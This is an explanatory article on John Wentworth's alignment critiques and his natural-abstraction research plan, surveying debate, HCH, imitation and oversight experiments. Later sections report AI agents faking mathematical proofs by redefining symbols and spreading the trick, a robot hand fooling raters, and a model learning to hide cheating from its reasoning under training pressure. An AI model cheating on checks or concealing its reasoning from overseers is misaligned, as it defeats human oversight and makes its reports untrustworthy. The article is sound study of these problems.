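# John Wentworth's "Why Not Just..." series on simple plans for AI alignment

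## The series and the theory-first plan behind it, from 2021

"Why Not Just..." is a series of posts that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2022 and 2023 on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum. Most of the posts take a popular idea for making advanced AI safe and give a simple reason why Wentworth expects it to fail. His own research is theoretical. In a May 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he discussed a plan to understand agency through "natural abstractions", the high-level concepts that he thinks many different minds would form of the same world.

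Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward those they rate highly. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network represents and computes internally. Wentworth expects little from RLHF and a great deal from interpretability, if someone first develops the theory it lacks. Throughout, he worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.

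The main posts, in order, are these:

- *Godzilla Strategies* (June 2022), on using one powerful AI to keep another in check
- *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (August 2022), on splitting the research into small parts for many workers
- a short post on why interpretable or aligned parts need not add up to an interpretable or aligned whole (August 2022)
- *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), which contains a proposal of Wentworth's own
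- *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (August 2022), on human overseers
- *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close* (August 2022), on models that imitate researchers
- *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022), on trial and error
- *Why Not Just... Build Weak AI Tools For AI Alignment Research?* (March 2023)
- *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023)

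In the post on problem factorization, Wentworth called the early posts uncharitable rants, which he wrote to expose the intuitions behind his views so that people could argue with those intuitions directly. He added that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

### The Plan

*The Plan*, a question-and-answer post from December 2021, describes Wentworth's alternative. He proposed that researchers first sort out their basic confusions about agency, meaning what it is for a system to have goals and a picture of the world and to act on them. They could then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them, which he called ambitious value learning. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate put AGI only 10 to 15 years away.

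Wentworth doubted that alignment could be solved by trial and error, the way most technology improves, because that requires some way of telling whether each version is closer to the goal than the last. Engineers can invent stand-in measures of alignment and improve on those, but he expected this to help about as much as extending the range of gliders would help someone reach the moon. Builders got from castles to skyscrapers through advances in metallurgy and the theory of beams and columns, not by stacking stone higher, and the tall buildings came near the end of that process. He still saw a role for experiments, mainly as a way to test and provoke theory. Failed attempts to build amplifiers, for example, led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

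Wentworth used "confusion" to mean the lack of a good framing. Nobody knows which questions about alignment matter most, which approximations hold, what is safe to ignore or how to break the problem up. People who launch satellites know these things about satellites and can expect them to hold for the next launch. He listed questions that he thought nobody could yet answer in a general way. Is an *E. coli* bacterium an agent, and does it have a model of its world? If two agents have quite different models of the world, how could an observer tell whether one is trying to help the other? Does a trained network contain smaller agents, and what do they want?

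That list is deliberately broad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main home of theoretical work on agents, had mostly asked how to design an AGI with guaranteed properties. Wentworth thought a theory of agents in general would be easier to find, because bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks all provide data for it. For example, MIRI's researchers used proof systems that prove things about their successors to study agents that copy themselves. Wentworth saw the same problem as a baseline model of evolution, and with small copying errors added, the theory could be checked against real organisms.

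Wentworth did not think short timelines changed the plan much. He would stop working on foundations and "slap something together" from whatever understanding existed by then only if AGI were some 18 to 24 months away.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that present methods are gliders and not early rockets, which Wentworth presents more as a judgment than as something he has shown. His unanswered questions show that a theory is missing, but not that engineers need it, since steam engines ran for a century before thermodynamics explained them. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) contains his fullest reply to doubts of this kind. He wrote there that mature engineering fields do not iterate much on the finished product. They test materials and components in isolation and use theory to predict how the pieces will behave together, which is why a new kind of bridge can stand at the first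 attempt. Where theory is weak, he argued, people are usually not measuring what they think they are measuring, and more testing does little to correct that.

### Natural abstraction and what it would do for interpretability

Wentworth chose to tackle confusion about abstraction first because so many other confusions can't be resolved until it is. Researchers need a general way to pick high-level things out of low-level detail before they can say whether a network contains an agent or has the concept "tree".

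The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds, trained or evolved in the same environment, will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so detailed knowledge of them soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the gas's total energy, number of molecules and volume still help predict its behavior. A superintelligence or an alien would settle on the same three quantities, because the physics of the gas, not the observer's design, determines which ones are useful. The hypothesis makes the much bigger claim that the same is true of concepts such as trees, cars and people.

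If it is true, interpretability has something definite to look for. The methods that Wentworth criticised in 2023 start from a guess about where a network keeps its concepts, such as in single neurons, directions in the space of activations, or simple components of the weight matrices. These units tend to be "polysemantic", meaning that each stands for several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this is because the researchers picked the wrong units, not because the world is endlessly complicated, as some people conclude. Describing a neural network as a decision tree would similarly require an absurdly large tree, and the fault would lie with the choice of trees. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is a set of categories for dividing up the world. He thinks the right categories are there to be discovered, and points to biology, where evolved gene networks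 turned out to be full of structure that people can understand.

He does not ask for perfect units, only for units that never fail badly, and a small calculation shows why that can be enough. Suppose a stated objective V stays within ε of the true utility U everywhere. Let a be the option that maximizes V, and b the option that maximizes U. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε,

so optimizing the approximation costs at most 2ε. Disaster needs a region where the approximation breaks down altogether, as when Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails and got useless thumbtacks. Wentworth's model of a definition that does not break down is mutual information. If engineers make sure that a device's stray radio signal has zero correlation with its secrets, a clever eavesdropper may still recover them from higher-order statistics. If the mutual information is zero, there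 is nothing to recover.

Wentworth divides the theory into two prongs. The first would establish which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, and the second which structures inside a trained network are natural units of representation. He hopes for a "grand theorem" that joins them by showing that certain internal structures tend to correspond to certain structures in the world. Researchers would then know what to look for in a network and what it represented. Since the theorem would cover many kinds of mind, they could expect the method to work on new architectures.

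In his August 2022 post on composition, Wentworth argues that even if ten thousand researchers each interpreted one small circuit, they might not understand the neural network as a whole. He understands transistors, processors, compilers and the code that trains a neural network, and how each is built from the last, but he still does not understand what goes on inside a trained network. He argues that a system made of aligned parts might likewise not be aligned, and that the same is true of corrigibility (accepting correction) and of being a mere tool. For example, someone could watch every logic gate in a computer and do nothing to stop a malicious program. He allows an exception for aligned agents capable enough to understand the whole system they belong to, but not for the limited, human-like workers in HCH, Paul Christiano's imagined tree of question-answerers.

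### "Just Retarget the Search"

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth noticed that people who proposed complicated alignment schemes often added that the schemes would work better with good interpretability tools. He argued that with good enough tools, one could drop the scheme and set the AI's goal directly.

The proposal assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept for a suitable target, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends. It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the model. Wentworth's follow-up of 15 August 2022, *What’s General-Purpose Search*, explains the term with route-finding. A path-finding algorithm accepts any start and end point, so giving it a new destination retargets it. It can also call itself on parts of the problem,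 such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle.

Given both assumptions, there are three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

Retargeting is attractive because, on Wentworth's account, it eliminates inner misalignment, the danger that a model ends up pursuing some goal other than the one its designers trained it for. RLHF and similar methods shape behaviour and leave developers to hope that the right goal forms inside the model, whereas retargeting writes the goal in directly. The outer problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue remains. Wentworth also noted that developers would probably have to write the target in the AI's own concept-language instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the retargeting during training, before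 a half-formed search settled on something else. He did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, called the idea an interesting baseline but preferred the complicated schemes. He doubted that the systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. He said that assuming they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that search takes a lot of computation. A model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans, which retargeting may not change.

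Wentworth replied that search need not mean brute force. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls makes the problem trivial, and the resulting straight-line distance is a good guide for the real search. This guide works for any two points, so it depends on the environment and not on the goal, and he expected trained systems to generate such guides for themselves. Shah then asked what exactly one would retarget, since such a system sets itself new subgoals all the time. Wentworth answered that one would retarget only the outermost call and let the recursive calls run as before. Shah accepted that a learned program could plausibly work this way and that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a lesser role.

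Another commenter illustrated that worry with the chess program Stockfish. Its strength comes partly from rules of thumb about who is winning and from tables of solved endgames. If its goal were changed to collecting pawns, most of this would be useless. One reply was that such a specialized system would not be an AGI, and that AGIs carry most of the risk.

Shah's other objection concerned interpretability tools that are only partly good. In debate, where two AIs argue before a human judge, even crude evidence about which neurons are active might let one side expose the other's plan, but retargeting cannot use evidence that crude. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on this and on whether a search process exists, and he offered no way around the tools problem. That problem seems to me the more damaging of the two for anyone who has to act soon, because retargeting gives nothing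 until interpretability is very good. The ability of today's chatbots to take on new tasks when the prompt changes adds little support for retargeting, because a prompt redirects a model from outside and leaves open whether the model contains a separate search whose target anyone could overwrite.

### The plan after 2021

Wentworth has reported on the plan near the end of each year. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he was slightly more optimistic than before. He revealed that a year earlier he had privately estimated the work would take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five to get them working in practice. He thought he was on schedule. He no longer aimed only at human values, and now wanted to find out empirically which targets, including corrigibility, an AI's internal language can express naturally.

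The practical work was already behind the theory. Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of 2022, but he did not have them by then. Attempts to compute them in the Game of Life, a simple grid world that evolves by fixed rules, "basically did not work", though a test on a small image-generating network went well. He said that when theory advances faster than practice, it can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was too small to worry about yet.

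The advance of 2023 was a new piece of mathematics, natural latents, which he developed with his collaborator David Lorell. A latent is a variable that a mind infers instead of observing. The earlier theory had needed infinite systems and a particular kind of graphical model, and handled approximation badly; natural latents removed all three limits. In the simplest version, take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the state of a gas at two well-separated times. A latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

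- **Mediation:** given L, the parts carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out L.

The energy of the gas is a natural latent. The general properties of dogs, an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, are roughly one too. These are the properties that many dogs share, apart from the details of any one dog.

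These conditions let concepts carry over between minds. Suppose a second mind explains the same observations with its own latent M, which also accounts for all the correlation between X₁ and X₂. By redundancy, L is a function of X₁ and also of X₂. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, L must be independent of itself given M, which is possible only if L does not vary once M is known. The first mind's concept is therefore a function of the second mind's.

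Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that conditions of this kind guarantee translation between two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions but may explain them differently. They also prove that no more general conditions guarantee this without further assumptions, and that the result is robust to small errors in the conditions. Their earlier paper had used a looser, probabilistic kind of latent with weaker guarantees, and they called it "mediocre" in the forum post on *Natural Latents*. A later proof that a latent of the looser kind implies one of the stricter kind let them clean up the theory. The result assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, but people and a much more capable AI would not agree on all of theirs. It also does not establish whether "what the user intends" is a natural latent of anything.

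The practical work went worse. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would work by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. The edits were supposed to match human concepts, such as moving one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. Wentworth defended using image networks instead of language models, arguing that pixels are closer to the physical world than words are. Other researchers disagreed, some because they thought text maps more cleanly onto human concepts and some because they thought interpretability methods often work better on large language models.

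At the end of 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent. He had counted on the field settling on a shared set of questions and methods, but had largely given up on that. He and Lorell thought they needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track. He also guessed that the excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown. In that case, he thought, AGI was perhaps ten years off and an AI winter was likely within a year or so, though no winter came. If the excitement was justified, he wrote, AI might be able to improve itself in only two or three years, and any good outcome would probably require handing much of the alignment research to AI, with human understanding as the main limit.

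*The Plan − 2025 Update* (31 December 2025) keeps the same outline. Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and describes the search for the next as "wide open, very exploratory". For the environment, the theory identifies which information matters at a distance, but not how to represent it or what laws connect the high-level variables. Work on the mind is further behind, and nobody knows in general how structure in the world ends up represented in a network. Wentworth's best guess at a foundation is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. One reader replied that the basic version of singular learning theory describes a learner that can survey every possible solution, while real training searches locally and may never reach solutions that such a learner would find.

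A second reader doubted that the plan could reach its target even if the theory succeeded. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind, so an AI built differently might not form them, even if "tree" is a natural concept. The same reader thought that Wentworth and Lorell had generalized too quickly from a few examples, and that their progress looked slow compared with their own estimates of how close they were. There is also a problem with the evidence for the hypothesis itself. When today's models converge on similar concepts, this may be because they all learned from human photographs, text and code. If so, the convergence is weak evidence of what a mind with other sources of data would learn.

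## Summer 2022: dividing the work among copies and imitating researchers

*Godzilla Strategies* takes its title from a joke about asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies it to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs argue with each other, or a partly aligned AI helps design its successor. He calls such plans brittle because people bring in the extra AI to catch problems they cannot spot themselves, so nobody would notice if it failed. Several readers answered that engineers routinely build reliable machines out of unreliable parts, as when error-correcting codes repair faulty memory. Wentworth replied that those codes rest on information theory, and that he would be far more hopeful if alignment had an equally solid theory. Eli, in *utilizing ai for alignment*, objected that researchers already use AI to work on AI whenever they run a Google search,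 which relies on the language model BERT. This example does little to answer the charge of brittleness, because a bad overseer can miss a catastrophe, whereas a bad search result only wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time.

### The infinite bureaucracy

In HCH, a person gets a hard question and only a short time to think about it. They can hand subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same, without limit. Developers would approximate this by training a model to answer as the person would and letting it call on copies of itself. A model that imitates a decent person should inherit that person's good intentions, and the tree of copies is supposed to supply the ability that one person lacks. Developers can also repeat the process by training a new model to give a small tree's answers in one step, then using copies of the new model to build the next tree.

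Debate, proposed in 2018, needs only two AIs and a judge. The full arguments may be too long for any human to check, but each debater reads the other's case and shows the judge exactly where it fails.

In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, Wentworth renames these schemes the Infinite Bureaucracy and the Extremely Long Jury Trial, because real bureaucracies and juries aren't known for being reliable. He thinks anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans split up intellectual work. Coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces, the boundaries that let a worker on one side ignore what happens on the other. People rarely find a good new way to divide a problem. An engineer commenting on the post described design teams of about ten people who had to explain things to one another constantly, because the best fix for a problem with a laser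 was sometimes to change an algorithm. The engineer thought that using a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

Wentworth's other argument applies even if every worker means well. Suppose that a worker deep in the tree drops the assigned question and replies with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. The worker above finds it compelling and passes it on. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are true.

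Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan that relies on division for the whole of alignment needs every subproblem to divide, and a single one that doesn't can spoil the result. When a reader pointed out that large companies achieve things that individuals cannot, he answered that a hundred people will of course do more in a month than one person, but he wanted to know whether they still would if each did only a small, simple task. HCH has to divide work that finely because its workers get so little time, while a team of AIs that can each work for hours and share notes doesn't have to.

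### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organization, ran the best-known test of such splitting between September and November 2018 and reported it in its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018). Volunteers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes per turn and left notes in a shared document and code in an editor for the next. The 98 people who signed up took 281 turns, about 47 hours of work, and solved four of the 40 problems they worked on.

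That score looks worse than it is, because 47 hours over 40 problems is about 70 minutes per problem, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Ought also reported that some participants could not have solved the puzzles in any format, that strangers introduced bugs, and that people needed several turns to learn to prepare the next person's work instead of pushing ahead with their own. The longest chain ran to 41 players and failed, probably because one wrong line of code remained until the end. Ought had meant the relay to be exploratory and drew no firm conclusion about whether problems can be factored.

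Wentworth's version is harsher. He gives the length of a turn as five minutes, though he is not sure, and he relies on one participant, who found the notes mostly useless and saw little progress carry over. In that participant's account, someone, usually the same person, would eventually ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The low success rate fits Wentworth's claim that this basically matches the official account, but Ought did not report the lone solver, and on at least one puzzle the players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. Another participant remembered ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read, but also turns that went well because somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Wentworth also gets the timing wrong. He recalls that the experiment had not yet happened in the summer of 2019,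 when he asked Christiano what the fallback would be once it failed. The relay had ended months before, though Ought was running other experiments that year.

Those other experiments resemble HCH more closely than the relay, which was a line rather than a tree. In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions with software called Mosaic, which showed each participant one small piece of a question, usually for 90 seconds. Most of the questions were reading comprehension from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly twelve times as long, and the groups finished only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". AI developers could accept a method that takes twelve times as long, because copies are cheap to run, but not one that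 fails on hard problems however much they spend. The one-hour sessions were too short to show which kind of method this was.

### Are copies better colleagues?

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these forums, thought that Wentworth had applied intuitions about human institutions without justifying their use here. Real workers have different interests, and they are expensive, so organizations economize on coordinators. Copies of one person have the same interests, and the tree can include as many coordinators as needed for free. Dai pointed out that economic models of why firms exist depend on conflicts of interest, and that most of the inefficiencies in those models disappear when the conflicts are removed.

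Wentworth had read the same literature but drew a different lesson from it. He thinks the hard part is working out who contributed what, and that this is at least as much a problem of information as of motive. Prices are useful even among people who want the same thing, because they show what something costs. Another commenter gave a supporting example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to report their exposure to the virus honestly, yet still spent hours every week negotiating rules. Charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection ended most of the negotiation. Wentworth added that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly worked toward the same goals and still had many coordination problems.

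On free labor, Wentworth noted that most institutions do not spend most of their budgets on coordinators, which suggests that extra coordinators soon stop helping. Dai was not satisfied. He too doubted HCH, but he still wanted a model of why shared goals and unlimited free labor together would not be enough, and Wentworth had offered only analogies and a mechanism.

Rohin Shah, whose doubts about retargeting the search came up earlier, had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. On a hard puzzle he expected a slowdown of more than fifty times. On an easier one he thought the fifth player might simply ignore the notes and work out the answer. He still thought bureaucracies a poor guide, for these reasons:

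- **Motives.** Bureaucrats often do not share the goals of their organization, whereas developers could train the AI workers just to do the task. Wentworth answered that the workers in these schemes imitate humans, so they should bring human habits with them.
- **Preparation.** A human organization must teach its procedures to every employee, but developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted this. He thought that if so much rested on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.
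- **Size.** If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree of 2^100 agents, about 10^30, which might have strategies that no human organization has. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can claim that a trend will reverse at sizes nobody has seen.

Shah conceded that the selection of persuasive messages could be a major problem, but he knew of no good real-world evidence that it makes teams worthless. He imagined that a coalition of his own copies, given time to practise, would do much better than he would alone. Wentworth imagined his copies politely refusing to join a bureaucracy, although he thought a small team of them would do far better than he does alone.

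### The lawyer and the business owner

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a different kind of test, called sandwiching. A non-expert works with a model that is more capable than they are but less reliable than a human expert, and researchers check whether the pair can match the expert. Cotra treated the outcome as unknown, but Wentworth thought it was already clear from everyday business. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, but not the law, has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would end up with a much better contract. He had seen the same problem with product designers who could not code and with mortgage customers who relied on a well-meaning salesman. He argued that such problems persist even though people have had centuries to solve them and could make plenty of money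 by doing so.

One commenter objected that sandwiching is a way to measure any oversight technique, not a form of factorization. Another thought that Wentworth's cases show only how slowly two human brains communicate. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) sets up an experiment close to the owner's situation. A user who knows little about software tries to get a model to write a product specification that fits intentions the user cannot fully put into words. An expert who took no part in the writing then evaluates the specification. Most other experiments use questions with known answers. They test whether the non-expert can draw on the model's knowledge, but leave out the lawyer's problem of finding out what the client wants.

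Even on that easier half, the results are modest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who judged a model's answers with various kinds of assistance did no better overall than people who just talked to the model. Its authors knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten that approach with human judges and a modern frontier model.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, got a better result with debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, with three short turns each. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards (p = 0.028). The final figure is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the first was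 below it partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not improve. This is an easier baseline for debate to beat than the one in *Confirmation bias*, because an AI assigned to each side in turn is wrong half the time, while a good model that chooses its own answer is usually right.

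Debate mostly didn't help weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of identical judges, a judge who was alone in its answer switched more often when it was right than when it was wrong, even though the correct judges had been more confident. In panels of different models, the effect reversed. This counts somewhat against the hope that identical copies will work together better than a mixed group of people.

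In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, it did not reliably beat judges who answered on their own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debater can also mislead a judge with entirely true evidence by choosing how to frame it.

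Some newer designs divide the work more cleverly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AIs cooperate to reduce a complicated disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check, and finds that this helps such judges. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on specialists who can't answer a question that spans several fields but can often still rule out some of the options. It combines many of these judgments to estimate how accurate a model is, without anyone knowing the right answers. Both designs depend on somebody having found a good interface, which Wentworth said was the hard part. His prediction has held up fairly well so far, since some methods help non-experts but no general method brings them up to expert level.

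### Mathematics, and cheating that spreads

Wentworth said in the comments that he would be much more optimistic about factoring problems in mathematics than in "anything touching the real world". A lemma's statement is an almost perfect interface, because people can use the lemma without knowing how it was proved, and a program can check every piece. Alignment research has no such automatic check for whether a subquestion left out an important consideration.

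Even a proof checker can miss cheating that it isn't designed to check for. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on open mathematical problems. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the text stayed the same but the statement became trivially true. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found these false proofs and copied the trick. It spread until the group had "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

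This resembles the selection that Wentworth described, since false answers spread through the group and crowded out honest work. But the proofs spread because a flawed checker had approved them, whereas the messages in Wentworth's scenario win out because they are persuasive. A better checker would have stopped the proofs, but alignment research has no equivalent check for a persuasive falsehood. In a separate incident, agents learned ways to cheat from a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread this way, since agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore weak evidence for Wentworth's case, in which every worker means well.

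### Asking for a post from 2050

*Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close* sets aside the tree and considers having a model produce the research that alignment researchers would have written, only faster. Wentworth calls this "easily the best" of the simple ideas. The output should be no worse than what the researchers would have produced themselves, and their intentions are about as good as one could hope for. He assumes for the sake of argument that inner misalignment is solved, but still finds serious problems.

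In the ideal version, developers would upload the researchers' minds and let them work for a long time in a quiet simulated laboratory. The version people usually have in mind uses a language model to predict text. If someone prompts it for a Wentworth post from 2050, a model that stays close to its training data will repeat what he has already written. A model that extrapolates well will produce the text most likely to exist under that heading in 2050. If it predicts that AGI will take over before then, the most likely author is an AI writing under Wentworth's name, whose post would presumably steer readers toward bringing about the takeover. So the model has to extrapolate far enough to be useful but not so far that it becomes dangerous, and nobody knows how wide that range is. Prompting for a post from the near future is safer than prompting for one from the distant future.

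One reader suggested asking instead for a post by someone who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth answered that a prompt only selects among the kinds of text the model has learned to expect, and that all its training text comes from this world. Fiction does not help, because a novel about a safer world contains what a writer in this world imagines about it. Developers would have to change the model's internals to get the text that people in such a world would write. Researchers had begun making such edits by 2022, but Wentworth did not think they were robust enough for a change this large.

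He measures how much help imitation can give in bits of optimization. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to reach. If the model assigns humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving AGI, survival takes 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32. A one-in-a-million chance takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The calculation uses the model's own estimate because that estimate determines the text it generates.

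If developers can edit the model so that it assumes no AI takes over, many of the remaining futures in the 5-bit case may contain researchers doing good work. In the 20-bit case, survival is so rare that freak events account for much of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a one in ten million chance of solving the problem and that nuclear war has a nine in ten million chance of stopping AI development first, for a total of one in a million. A model that assumes only "no takeover" will then describe the aftermath of a war nine times out of ten, and few people there will be writing alignment research. To avoid this, developers must specify the imagined world in great detail. Imitation therefore works best for people who have nearly solved the problem already, which is the point of the title.

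Commenters proposed several repairs:

- Have the model predict the same researcher waking up on the same date over and over, with a written record of all previous work but no memory of it. The prediction never has to reach far into the future, and the model can occasionally consult the real researcher to stay on track. Some danger remains if a takeover could happen within the repeated period.
- Run thousands of imitations of today's researchers in parallel, have them criticise their own ideas, and pass the promising ones to humans.
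- Specify a series of ordinary events that lead to a safer world, such as weather on election days that keeps the right voters at home, so that politicians who favor strict AI regulation win. Each day's weather is unremarkable, so the model does not have to imagine anything strange. The commenter who suggested this saw the catch, which is that the model might decide that a powerful AI was controlling the weather.

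The parallel version looks the most practical because it doesn't require distant dates or imaginary worlds. But it lacks the decades of accumulated thought that made a post from 2050 attractive, and people have to judge which ideas are good, a problem Wentworth discussed the following year.

Despite his objections, Wentworth wrote that if a language model reached human-level intelligence next month and nobody could delay its release, its user should absolutely ask it for alignment research. The user should start with research dated only a little way into the future, and read each result before asking for more, in case it contains a warning or a better plan. Developers have since trained their models to follow instructions as well as continue documents, so a request for a post from 2050 now mostly gets an assistant's attempt at one. This makes the model less likely to accidentally write what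 a future AI would write. It also weakens the original case for imitation, because the model no longer simply writes what a well-meaning researcher would have written.

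## August 2022: why trial and error and oversight may miss fatal problems

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth explains why he expects this loop to fail for advanced AI. He first argues that if trial and error can solve alignment, people will probably solve it that way and survive. In most futures where AI kills everyone, therefore, the loop has failed, and he concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those futures.

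One reader objected that hard cases deserve effort only if effort can achieve something there, and that technical fields usually progress by iterating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that iteration works with probability 0.6, and that a year of research would add 0.01 to the chance of survival in that case. The overall gain is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Iteration fails with probability 0.4. If a year of research aimed at that harder case would add 0.02, the overall gain is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, and Wentworth's advice to focus on it is right. If it would add only 0.005, the gain is 0.002 and the advice is wrong. With these probabilities, the advice is right if research on the hard case is more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as effective as research on the easy one.

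Wentworth, however, thinks that relying on the loop will fail with probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.95 instead of 0.4, research on the hard case is the better choice as long as it is more than a nineteenth as effective as the alternative. So his advice rests mostly on this estimate, and much less on the conditional argument. The reader was also told that a main line of work on the hard case is making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on, and that this is why interpretability is valuable.

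People usually give two reasons why trial and error might fail. AI abilities might jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to work the first time, or a model might behave well in tests to deceive its makers. A commenter thought the real trouble was irreversible catastrophe, with or without a jump. In the commenter's view, iteration may eventually find a solution, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so within the attempts available, and the problem keeps changing as the systems improve. Wentworth agreed, though most of his post is about simpler failures that need neither a jump nor a deceptive AI.

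### Training problems out of sight

A hypothetical software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but also stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software fails silently. Customers are no better off, and over time they are probably worse off, because nobody sees the remaining problems.

Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. It fixes some problems, but it also favors any behavior whose faults the raters tend to overlook. The AI doesn't have to be clever or want to deceive anyone for this to happen. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment method he knows of that makes problems less visible. One of the disasters he considers most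 likely is that a company sees warning signs and trains them away without fixing the causes.

The robot hand example doesn't quite fit his argument, because trial and error worked in that case. OpenAI's researchers, who reported it in 2017, noticed the trick and added lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. Wentworth also considers the objection that organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that disasters do result, and that they haven't killed everyone only because twentieth-century technology made that hard.

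Google has measured this effect well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. To estimate what training on the reasoning does, Google's researchers analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the model's safety report. Terms related to cheating fell by 61 percent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

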